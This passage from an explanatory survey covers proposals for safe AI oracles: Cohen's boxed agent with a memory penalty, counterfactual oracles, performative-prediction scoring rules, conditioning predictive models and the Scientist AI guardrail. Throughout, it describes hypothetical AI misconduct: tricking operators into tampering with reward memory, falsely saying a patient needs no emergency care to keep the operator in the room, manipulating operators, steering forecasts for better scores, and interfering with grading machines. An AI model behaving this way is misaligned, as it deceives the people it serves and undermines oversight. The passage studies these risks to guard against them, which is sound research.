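4. Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The system has to learn where its rewards come from. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit every observation as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second belief, the system could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. So even a sealed room and a one-episode horizon don't rule out plans to affect the outside world.

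### How the memory penalty works

Their remedy is a prior, a set of starting probabilities for competing models of the world. Each model is a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. It can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode. Its starting probability includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/10, this factor is 10⁻²⁰ times as large for a model that needs 20 more cells than another.

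A model in which rewards depend only on the room can leave the outside world unchanged during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. A model in which outside events change the reward has to compute those events before it outputs the reward, while memory use is still penalized. If two models make the same predictions about what the system actually observes, evidence can't change the odds between them, so the penalty's effect on those odds is permanent.

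Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that the system's actions in that episode cause. Their theorem is:

lim(β→0) P(after some episode *i*₀, the system's most probable model is always benign) = 1

People can therefore make the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes this takes or guarantee good behaviour before then.

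It also needs several assumptions. The room must not leak, and nobody may tamper with the computer. The true model of the world must be among those the system considers, so the system has to consider an enormous number of models, some of which simulate the entire world. Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must also use more memory than the true one.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and used the width of a neural network's widest hidden layer as a rough measure of memory. Networks for tasks with more variables were generally wider. A task with 2 variables needed 20 units, and two walking tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. But a pendulum task with 3 variables needed only 8, and the fourfold gap between the walking tasks shows that something besides the number of variables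 matters. Cohen and colleagues call these figures preliminary. A better test would compare models of one environment with models of the same environment plus its surroundings.

The theorem also has little to do with bounded computation in the sense of the feasibility claim, because the memory limit applies to each model of the world and not to the system that compares the models. That system would need far more computing power than anyone could build. Cohen and colleagues hope designers can carry some of its features over to practical systems, which would need their own proofs.

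### Objections and replies

Cohen invited objections in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and paid for the best ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the system would give answers that look good to the operator but may not be good. Another comment gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so would make the operator leave, and the system would receive no reward for the rest of the episode, so it says no. Cohen agreed that the system suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room. Giving a single reward for the whole episode would remove the incentive to keep the operator there, but not the incentive to sound convincing.

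Cohen mainly replied that a misleading answer from a system with no outside ambitions isn't a catastrophe, so people can experiment. They could test a proposal outside the room, return, and ask the system for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. A critic noted that this argument would also be written to convince, so people would need a counterargument, then another, and the number of arguments to examine would grow exponentially. Cohen accepted this and suggested putting two competing systems in the room to debate each other.

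The 2021 article describes another variant, which rewards the system for improving the operator's forecasts. After the conversation, the operator gives a probability *p* that some event will happen. The system scores log(*p*) if it happens and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If the engineer becomes 90% sure that a cell will survive a thousand charges, the system scores −0.11 if she is right and −2.30 if she is wrong (using natural logarithms), so misleading her would lower its score. This gives the system a reason to inform her, though perhaps about whatever would most improve her forecasts instead of what she asked.

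Wei Dai, another forum participant, worried that the system might earn high rewards by talking the operator into a world view that calls for generosity towards it, and that the operator might then spread that view outside. Cohen thought that a disaster such as extinction was unlikely if the system wasn't aiming for it. He suggested having a second person watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of manipulation. His critic replied that repeatedly fixing the set-up and trying again would increase the chance of eventually hitting on a catastrophic form of manipulation.

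A more technical objection was that the most probable model might contain a simulated planner that predicts accurately until it sees a chance to mislead. Each false prediction would make that model less probable, so it could cause trouble only a finite number of times, though once might be enough. Cohen conceded about a one-in-five chance that such planners would dominate under the prior being discussed, an earlier one that penalised computing time, and he later replaced it with the memory penalty. The new theorem still covers only the long run. In the article, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the world to make elaborate plans.

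Participants also questioned whether the room would contain the system. Cohen described a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator would type by blocking laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum would set off explosives. A critic still didn't trust the design, because a superintelligent system might know physics that people don't. Ordinary users of an oracle wouldn't have even a simple sealed room, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

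### What undecidability rules out

The sealed room would be unnecessary if a program could reliably tell safe oracles from harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program can make this distinction for every possible program.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, harms people. The new program would harm people exactly when *T* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

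Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and concluded that no procedure can guarantee that it stays contained. But as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out, the proof covers only the case of arbitrary programs.

A system with fixed limits can be checked by running it. If a program can run for at most a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that long and see what it does. A fixed memory limit also makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether a program will ever stop. A memory of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible states, and a program that uses no randomness or new input will loop forever once it repeats a state. If it hasn't stopped after 2^*N* steps, it never will.

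These checks can require too much computation to be feasible. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A time limit makes checking one question much faster, but the checker may have to do as much work as the oracle. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, implies that no checker can be much faster than this for every program. Checking all possible questions takes even longer, since there are about 10³⁰¹ questions of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters.

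Even if we know what an oracle will print, we also may not know whether the text is harmful, since a reader can miss a dangerous step. This problem doesn't arise in the proof, because the program has an explicit harmful operation.

People can nevertheless prove useful things about one design they have chosen. Suppose they put an oracle inside a short program that stops it after a million steps and compares its output with 32 permitted answers. If the output matches one of them, the program prints it; otherwise it prints nothing. As long as the oracle has no other way to send output, a programmer can prove that nothing else will reach the user, without understanding how the oracle works. (The Scientist AI proposal includes a conditional proof for a more ambitious design.)

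The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues themselves use as an illustration, supports this point. It asks which simple machine of a given size writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can answer it for every size. In 2016, the best known machine with five working states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether another could run longer before stopping. In 2024, an online collaboration completed a computer-checked proof that none could.

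Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that engineers already verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argued that this wouldn't help with a superintelligence, which would need a general programming language and data about the whole world to tackle problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true of the system they had in mind, but a battery oracle could work with a more restricted language and much less data.

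### Users whose interests conflict

An oracle that passed all these checks could still serve people who are working against each other. Mattsson and colleagues proved that an AI can't fully help a defender, give any protection from the attacker and make its advice readable by both. They also proved that it can meet any two of these requirements if the attacker can't find his best plan unaided. It can advise only the defender, publish its advice and help both, or say nothing and help neither.

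They extended the theorem to a game about guarding two targets. The defender divides guards of different strengths between the targets, and the attacker chooses one to attack. His best plan depends on whether she can divide the guards' total strength exactly in half, a question that computer scientists believe is very hard in general. He should attack each target half the time if she can't, and the first target two-thirds of the time if she can. If she publishes her best plan, he can work out from it which case applies.

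An oracle can't always avoid the problem by answering only the defender. Mattsson and colleagues also found a game in which a loyal, well-informed AI that speaks privately to the defender leaves her worse off. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses left or right at the same time. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

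| | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, the defender declines to guess because a wrong guess is too risky. The attacker therefore chooses right, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, the defender can always guess correctly. The attacker knows this and chooses left, so the defender gets only 2. The AI always gives her the most helpful answer available, but she is worse off than she would be without it.

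Public advice can do more damage. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. Now suppose an AI knows the defender's strength and can prove it to the attacker. When she is strong, the AI announces this, the attacker leaves her alone, and she gets 3. When she is weak, the AI says nothing, so the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. On average, the AI lowers her payoff from 2 to −3.5.

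Limiting the length of the answers wouldn't help in either game, because each game needs only a one-bit answer. The defender would do better if the oracle could commit in advance to staying silent. An oracle that decides case by case what would help her most can't make that commitment, because once it knows she is strong, saying so helps her most.

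## Formal results on predictions that change what they predict

An oracle's advice can do harm even when its readers have no opponent, because an answer can change the facts it describes. If a trusted oracle says a bank is about to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. It already happens with ordinary forecasts. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that crime predictions affect where police go, and so how much crime there is.

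An oracle that aims only to answer the current question accurately can still gain by steering events, because some futures are easier to predict than others.

### Why accuracy rewards steering

The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is a standard way to grade forecasts. If an oracle announces the probability *p*, its loss is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Lower is better. When the event's true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

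*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures the oracle's error, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. If the oracle's announcement cannot change *q*, the oracle can reduce only the error, so it does best by announcing *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report gets the best expected score.

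Now suppose the event is a lithium shortage next year. Announcing a high probability leads battery makers to stockpile, which makes a shortage more likely, so that *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Substituting this into the formula gives an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.1*p*.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
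| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only an announcement of 0.4 matches the resulting probability, but the oracle gets a lower loss by announcing 0. It then tells battery makers that a shortage is impossible when the probability is 0.2.

In this case the false report happens to make a shortage less likely. If the actual probability were 0.3 + 0.5*p* instead, the expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1*p*, and the oracle would minimize it by announcing that a shortage was certain, which would raise the probability to 0.8. The oracle has no preference about lithium in either case.

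A cap on computation does little to prevent this steering, since the oracle needs to know only roughly how its readers react.

### Scoring rules and fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) examines whether a different scoring rule could solve the problem. The paper models the world's reaction as a function *f*, where announcing *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*). A fixed point is a prediction that is correct once the oracle publishes it, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. The paper uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on a probability only if it is still correct after she has read it.

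They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some situations. A report that is not a fixed point can score better even when there is exactly one fixed point. If *f* is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point (leaving aside predictions of complete certainty).

The lithium example shows why. If the oracle lowers its announcement from 0.40 to 0.39, the actual probability falls to 0.395. The error adds 0.000025 to the expected loss, but the fall in uncertainty subtracts about 0.001, some forty times as much. Near the fixed point, a small misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected loss, while the reduction from steering the outcome is roughly proportional to the size of the change.

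The distortion is smaller when the oracle has less influence. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the gap between the best-scoring report and the actual probability is at most the strength of the influence (0.5 in the lithium example) times the report's distance from 1/2. If the influence were 0.1 and the fixed point were still 0.4, the oracle would announce about 0.388 and the actual probability would be about 0.399, a gap of only about 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions. In the 948 simulations that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

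For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided that the designer knows a limit on the oracle's influence. The price is that the stakes have to vary enormously. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee at all. (An earlier paper, Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no predictions. It offered a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes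 audits.)

A more promising approach is to change what the oracle optimises, so that it never chooses a report for its effect on the probability. The oracle can treat the current probability as given, report it, observe how the world reacts, and then report the new probability. In the lithium example, an oracle that first reports 0 would then report 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching 0.4. Repeated retraining on new outcomes can work this way.

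### Several predictions that would all come true

Honesty doesn't settle what the oracle should report if there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. When it announces the probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the AI could truthfully announce any of them. The expected quadratic loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the AI's expected accuracy score is the same whether the bank is probably safe or will probably collapse.

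An AI that didn't restrict itself to fixed points would do even better by announcing that a run was certain. The actual probability would then be 0.946, and the expected loss would be 0.054, the lowest available. Retraining repeatedly would avoid this extreme, but the bank's risk of a run would then depend on the starting guess. Guesses below 0.6 lead towards 0.1, and guesses between 0.6 and 1 lead towards 0.9.

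One remedy is to have the oracle choose whichever fixed point is better for people, but this requires somebody to specify what "better" means, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes.

Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a forecasting system that seems to be set up only to maximise accuracy. People buy shares and vote based on its answers, so the answers shape events. A later forum post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, lists self-fulfilling prophecies and a nudge towards a more predictable world among the story's problems. As an extreme case of the second problem, some researchers observe that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. An oracle would need enormous influence to act on that observation, but a widely read newspaper is enough for the bank example.

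### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If a forecaster predicts many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If the forecaster predicts few cases, the government does nothing and there are many, so the forecast is wrong either way.

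The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each decision, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. The forecast may still affect which decision the government makes, but it no longer affects whether the prediction for that decision is correct. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch without saying what she would order. The prediction could still influence her choice of meal, so she needs to describe the options in more detail.

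Conditional forecasts create a new incentive, however, because the oracle can influence which decision people make. Suppose the battery engineer can build one of two prototypes. Prototype A has a 50% chance of working and prototype B has a 25% chance. She will build whichever has the higher forecast. If the oracle is honest, she builds A and its expected loss is 0.25. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, she builds B and its expected loss falls to about 0.19, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody ever tests the false forecast about A. (The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.)

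Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and they examined two alternatives. In the first, the engineer could base the oracle's reward mainly on how well her project turns out, which gives the oracle a reason to recommend A. But she would have to specify how much she values each outcome, which is easy if she cares only about whether the prototype works and much harder if she also cares about cost, pollution and her colleagues' jobs.

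Their other solution is to score only the error term, (*p* − *q*)², and remove the uncertainty term. The oracle then gains nothing from choosing a future that is easier to predict. In the lithium example, announcing 0 gives a loss of 0.04 and announcing 0.4 gives a loss of 0. Since nobody knows *q*, the operator has to estimate it from at least two outcomes for each decision under the same forecast. This is practical for a batch of a thousand battery cells but not for a single bank. This score also gives the oracle no reason to prefer any of the bank's three fixed points, since the loss is 0 at each of them.

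Hudson's solution is to use two or more oracles in a zero-sum competition. With two, each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. Steering the engineer towards an easily predicted prototype would improve both oracles' accuracy equally, so neither would gain. Suppose both falsely give A a 20% chance. If one switches to the honest forecast of 50% and the engineer acts on the more favourable forecast, she builds A. The honest oracle's expected loss is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so switching raises its expected score from 0 to 0.09.

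Hudson proved that when all the oracles know the true probabilities and the user acts on the most favourable forecast for each option, in every equilibrium she chooses the option she would prefer if she knew those probabilities, and the oracles report honestly about that option. Hudson also showed that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

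Hudson then tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing a simulated user's choice. Models trained without zero-sum competition predicted the outcomes of chosen actions very accurately, but their forecasts across all actions became worse and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The simulation supports the theory, but its user followed a simple formula. The proofs also don't cover oracles with different information.

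### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle, proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke, removes the reward for influencing people by paying the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. A person asks about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer *o*, which goes into secure storage.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare.
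4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F*, compares it with *o* and pays the reward.

Let *I*ₑ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*)

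The oracle can affect its expected reward only through the cases with an erasure. In those cases *F* doesn't depend on *o*, because nobody has seen *o*. The scoring rule is therefore proper, and the best answer is E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given the erasure event *E*. A message that persuades people to release the oracle doesn't increase its reward, because the oracle has already received a reward of 0 by the time anyone reads the message.

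The answer can be as long as the user likes, unlike the low-bandwidth oracle's. A user can also ask many questions at once, with a reward equal to *I*ₑ times the sum of the scores. But each question must be precise enough for an automatic system to grade the answer. A user can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if people are willing to carry out the treatment after an erasure, without having read the answer.

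The main drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. If the lithium shortage would have a 30% chance without an announcement, the oracle reports 30%. After people read this, the actual probability becomes 35%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this effect with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, learned to predict each company's profit. After an erasure, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a baseline profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

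The network learned only from the episodes with an erasure. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the public ones. A perfectly trained network underestimates the profit in every public episode, because the actual profit is 1.3 times its prediction.

The experiment shows what the design sacrifices, but it provides little evidence about whether the design would restrain a capable oracle, because such a small network cannot plan an escape. The gap between private and public profits also follows a simple formula in the experiment. Users who knew the formula could correct for the gap, but with a real company they would have to estimate how investors would react.

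### The counterfactual oracle as a training method

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains how the design would work in machine learning. In supervised learning, the training process compares a system's output with a correct answer and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "erasure" means that the training process has selected that episode for learning. People read the answers from all the other episodes, and the system learns nothing from those.

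The random selection happens after the oracle has answered, so the answer can't depend on whether the question will become training data. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that this rules out any noticeable difference between the questions used for training and the rest. Good behaviour on the training questions should therefore carry over to the questions whose answers people read. The oracle also keeps learning after release, so it can adapt as the world changes.

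The method makes learning slow. If it erases 1% of answers, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions learns from about 100 of them, and some may take years to resolve. Users also have to do without those 100 answers. They may be tempted to ask an important question again in different words, but the new answer would then influence the outcome used to grade the erased one.

Dai originally wrote that a secure grading system would prevent the oracle from cheating, but changed his mind after a discussion with other researchers. Alex Turner objected that a physical machine does the grading, and a capable enough oracle might interfere with it. Training may not distinguish a system that tries to match the correct answer from one that tries to make the machine record a low loss. This is a version of the hidden-planner problem that Langosco raised. Dai also worried about a system that tried to change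 the correct answer itself. He concluded that training has to produce a system that ignores its own influence on the correct answer, and he called such a system "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

The learning algorithm also affects whether a model learns to influence its later questions. One participant imagined an algorithm that randomises a model's weights after each failure and leaves them unchanged after each success. Over a long enough time, it would favour models that arrange for their later questions to be easy. Gradient descent on one question at a time works against this tendency, and so does gradient descent on recorded data. Methods that train many models and keep the ones with the best long-run record could bring it back.

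### What the training data leave open

Training on recorded data never rewards a system for influencing events. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that such data contain no cases in which the system should have ignored its influence. A system that ignores the effects of its predictions ("consequence-blind") and one that takes them into account ("consequence-aware") can fit the data equally well.

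They would give different answers about lithium. A consequence-aware oracle announces 0 to get the lowest loss. A consequence-blind oracle treats the probability as something it can't change and reports its best estimate. Hudson lists several ways in which an oracle could become consequence-aware. It might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might simply generalise in that way when people start using it. Companies might also keep whichever oracles have the best records, including those that owe their records to influence. (The Scientist AI proposal tries to deal with performative prediction through the way it trains its system.)

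A counterfactual oracle is safer to the extent that it is consequence-blind, but other oracles can undermine this. If two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of computer chips, each oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its answer but people still see the other oracle's. Each therefore has to take the other's prediction into account.

Under the formula from the experiment with 26 companies, if one oracle published a profit forecast of 6, the other would predict 7.8. The first would then respond with 8.88 and the second with about 9.53, and the forecasts would approach 10.5, the same fixed point that a single oracle would have reached if people could always read its answers. When there are several fixed points, as in the bank example, the two oracles could settle on a bad one.

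A commenter on Dai's post suggested that oracles could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that all their answers disappear together. One company could do this with its own oracles, but rival companies would have to agree to lose their forecasts at the same times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that oracles would have to predict a world where no oracles can exist, and says nobody knows how to train them to do this.

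### Asking a model to predict a different world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) looks for a way to get such predictions from large language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in its training data. A prompt then acts as a condition, and the model predicts what probably comes next given that the prompt's text exists. To get a better battery, the engineer could give the model the title page of a report by an excellent team of human chemists and have it predict the rest.

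The wording of the condition can greatly change the model's output. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. This doesn't mean that the model had one, because it predicts what a document would contain, even if the document would be wrong.

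The approach becomes dangerous when a condition is very unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to human chemists publishing a report on a revolutionary battery this week, and one in 100,000 to a hidden, hostile AI publishing the same report. Given that the report exists, the AI is ten times as likely as the chemists to have written it. The engineer would then be reading the model's prediction of what a hostile AI would write.

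Hubinger and colleagues considered three ways to prevent self-fulfilling predictions:

- **Predict a world in which nobody reads the prediction.** People could commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask what happens in that case. But other AI systems might still predict what the model would have said, so they think the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all.
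- **Predict the past.** An answer can't affect events that have already happened. However, the model knows that somebody eventually built it, and it may steer its account of the past towards its own creation.
- **Train the model to be consequence-blind.** An answer can affect the world through so many routes that consequence-blindness is hard even to define.

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss limiting requests to work that skilled people could plausibly produce, which makes it less likely that the model will predict what an AI author would write. They think that careful conditioning could yield work at the level of the best human groups, but not work beyond anything people could do. That would be enough for the feasibility claim, because an oracle that could reliably predict the work of a first-rate chemistry team would be very useful and wouldn't need to improve itself. It is uncertain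 whether training produces a model that only predicts, since they mostly assume this when they discuss conditions.

### Questions that remain safe and useful

Many useful questions have answers that don't depend on whether anyone hears them. A battery cell's capacity in a standard test is the same whatever the oracle announces, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works. The same is true of most questions about chemistry, engineering and mathematics, and roughly true of some short-term forecasts about people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some forecasters predicted only over periods too short for new public health measures to have much effect on the numbers.

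Armstrong and O'Rourke identify another suitable group of questions, which they call top-answer-preserving. Publishing the answer to one of these questions may change events, but not which answer is best. In their experiment, a prediction raises the profit of the company that already has the highest profit, so the answer to "Which company will make the most?" stays correct even though the predicted amount is wrong. An investor who needs only the ranking could use such an oracle safely.

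When the outcome depends on the user's decision, she can ask for a separate forecast for each option. She should be wary of a forecast that leads her to reject an option she would otherwise have chosen, because she may never find out whether it was true. A small test of the rejected option, or a competing oracle, would give her some protection.

The least suitable questions are those where predicting an outcome is enough to bring it about. If the engineer asked a widely trusted oracle which battery standard the industry would adopt, manufacturers might adopt whichever one it named. The oracle would then get a perfect score even if it had named the worst standard.

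## The Scientist AI proposal and its conditional proof of safety

Scientist AI is the most developed current proposal for an honest oracle. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "this cell will survive a thousand charges" and returns the probability that it is true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues introduced the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain conditions hold.

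AI companies usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that both steps can give a system goals. People write to achieve their own goals, and a model that imitates them may pick up those goals. Rewards can also lead a capable system to take control of whatever supplies them, much as a grizzly trained to do tricks for fish could take the fish once it is grown.

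Predicting text accurately isn't enough for honesty either, because people often write things that aren't true.

### From a source to an answer

The process begins with labelling the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date.

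| Source | What the dataset records | What the system has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's data sheet: "Our electrolyte is stable at 4.5 volts" | The supplier made this claim in 2025 | Whether the electrolyte is stable at 4.5 volts |
| A voltmeter's log | The voltage at each moment | What caused the changes |
| A forum post: "Red is the best colour" | The writer posted these words | What the writer prefers |

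If the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that with labelled records, the extra text would mainly be evidence about the people who write such things.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from a prior and taking all the data into account. In symbols,

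*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is any background the user supplies, *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records. The Predictor's estimate of this probability is *Q*(*y* | *x*).

The supplier's claim shows how a record counts as evidence. Suppose the prior gives the electrolyte a 50% chance of being stable, and the supplier would publish the claim with 90% probability if the electrolyte were stable and 60% if it were not. The claim raises the probability of stability only to 60%. If an independent laboratory also reports stability, and had a 90% chance of reporting it if the electrolyte were stable and 10% if it were not, the probability rises to about 93%.

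A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question. If the engineer asks whether her cell will survive a thousand charges, it might propose "the electrolyte is stable at 4.5 volts". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a 93% chance of being true, and gives the cell an 80% chance of surviving if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The cell's overall chance of surviving is then 0.93 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.10, or about 75%. A real system would average over many sets of intermediate statements, and the engineer could read them.

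The Explainer also helps train the Predictor. Whenever a record consists of someone claiming *x*, the Explainer has to include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations. This gives the Predictor practice at judging whether claims are true, as well as learning which claims people make.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer (which they call the generator) doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the Predictor, because the Predictor assigns all the probabilities. This would be entirely right if those probabilities were perfectly consistent, since the choice of intermediate statements would then not affect the answer. But the probabilities are only approximately consistent, so a badly chosen set of statements could still shift the answer.

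### Withholding dangerous answers

Before an answer goes out, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would increase the risk of some harmful event *H*, which the designers specify. The guardrail compares log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | release the answer) − logit *Q*(*H* | release nothing)

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns "noprediction". The 75% estimate for the battery cell would presumably pass.

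LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of an answer the system would withhold. A user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the statement is true, and the guardrail predicts a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that figure. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, Δ is about 3.75. This is far above a threshold of 0.1, which would let the odds of harm rise by only about 10%, so the system would withhold the answer.

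Log-odds make the guardrail very sensitive to rare harms and much less sensitive to common ones. With a threshold of 0.1, it would release an answer that raised the probability of harm from 50% to 52%, because Δ would be only 0.08.

A refusal can also be informative. If the system gave low probabilities for recipes that would fail but refused to assess recipes that might work, a user could submit a hundred recipes and keep the ones it refused. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to withhold answers about the failing recipes too.

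### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid giving the Predictor an incentive to steer the events it forecasts. Nothing in the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers.

This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results or from users' approval. Developers also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by checking how accurate each version's forecasts were after release, because a version might have influenced the events it forecast. They can't feed those events back into the same training run either, although they can include them as ordinary records in the dataset for a later run.

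The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers. During training, it answers questions of the form "What would be the probability of *y* if the system announced *q*?" The announcement is an explicit input, so the Predictor can take performative prediction into account without choosing the announcement. If several announcements would come true, as in the bank run example, ordinary software chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect. That rule could favour the 10% forecast because a bank run would do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

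Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. Let σ be a relabelling of future events that changes neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. If σ*Q* is the Predictor with its questions relabelled in this way, training must satisfy

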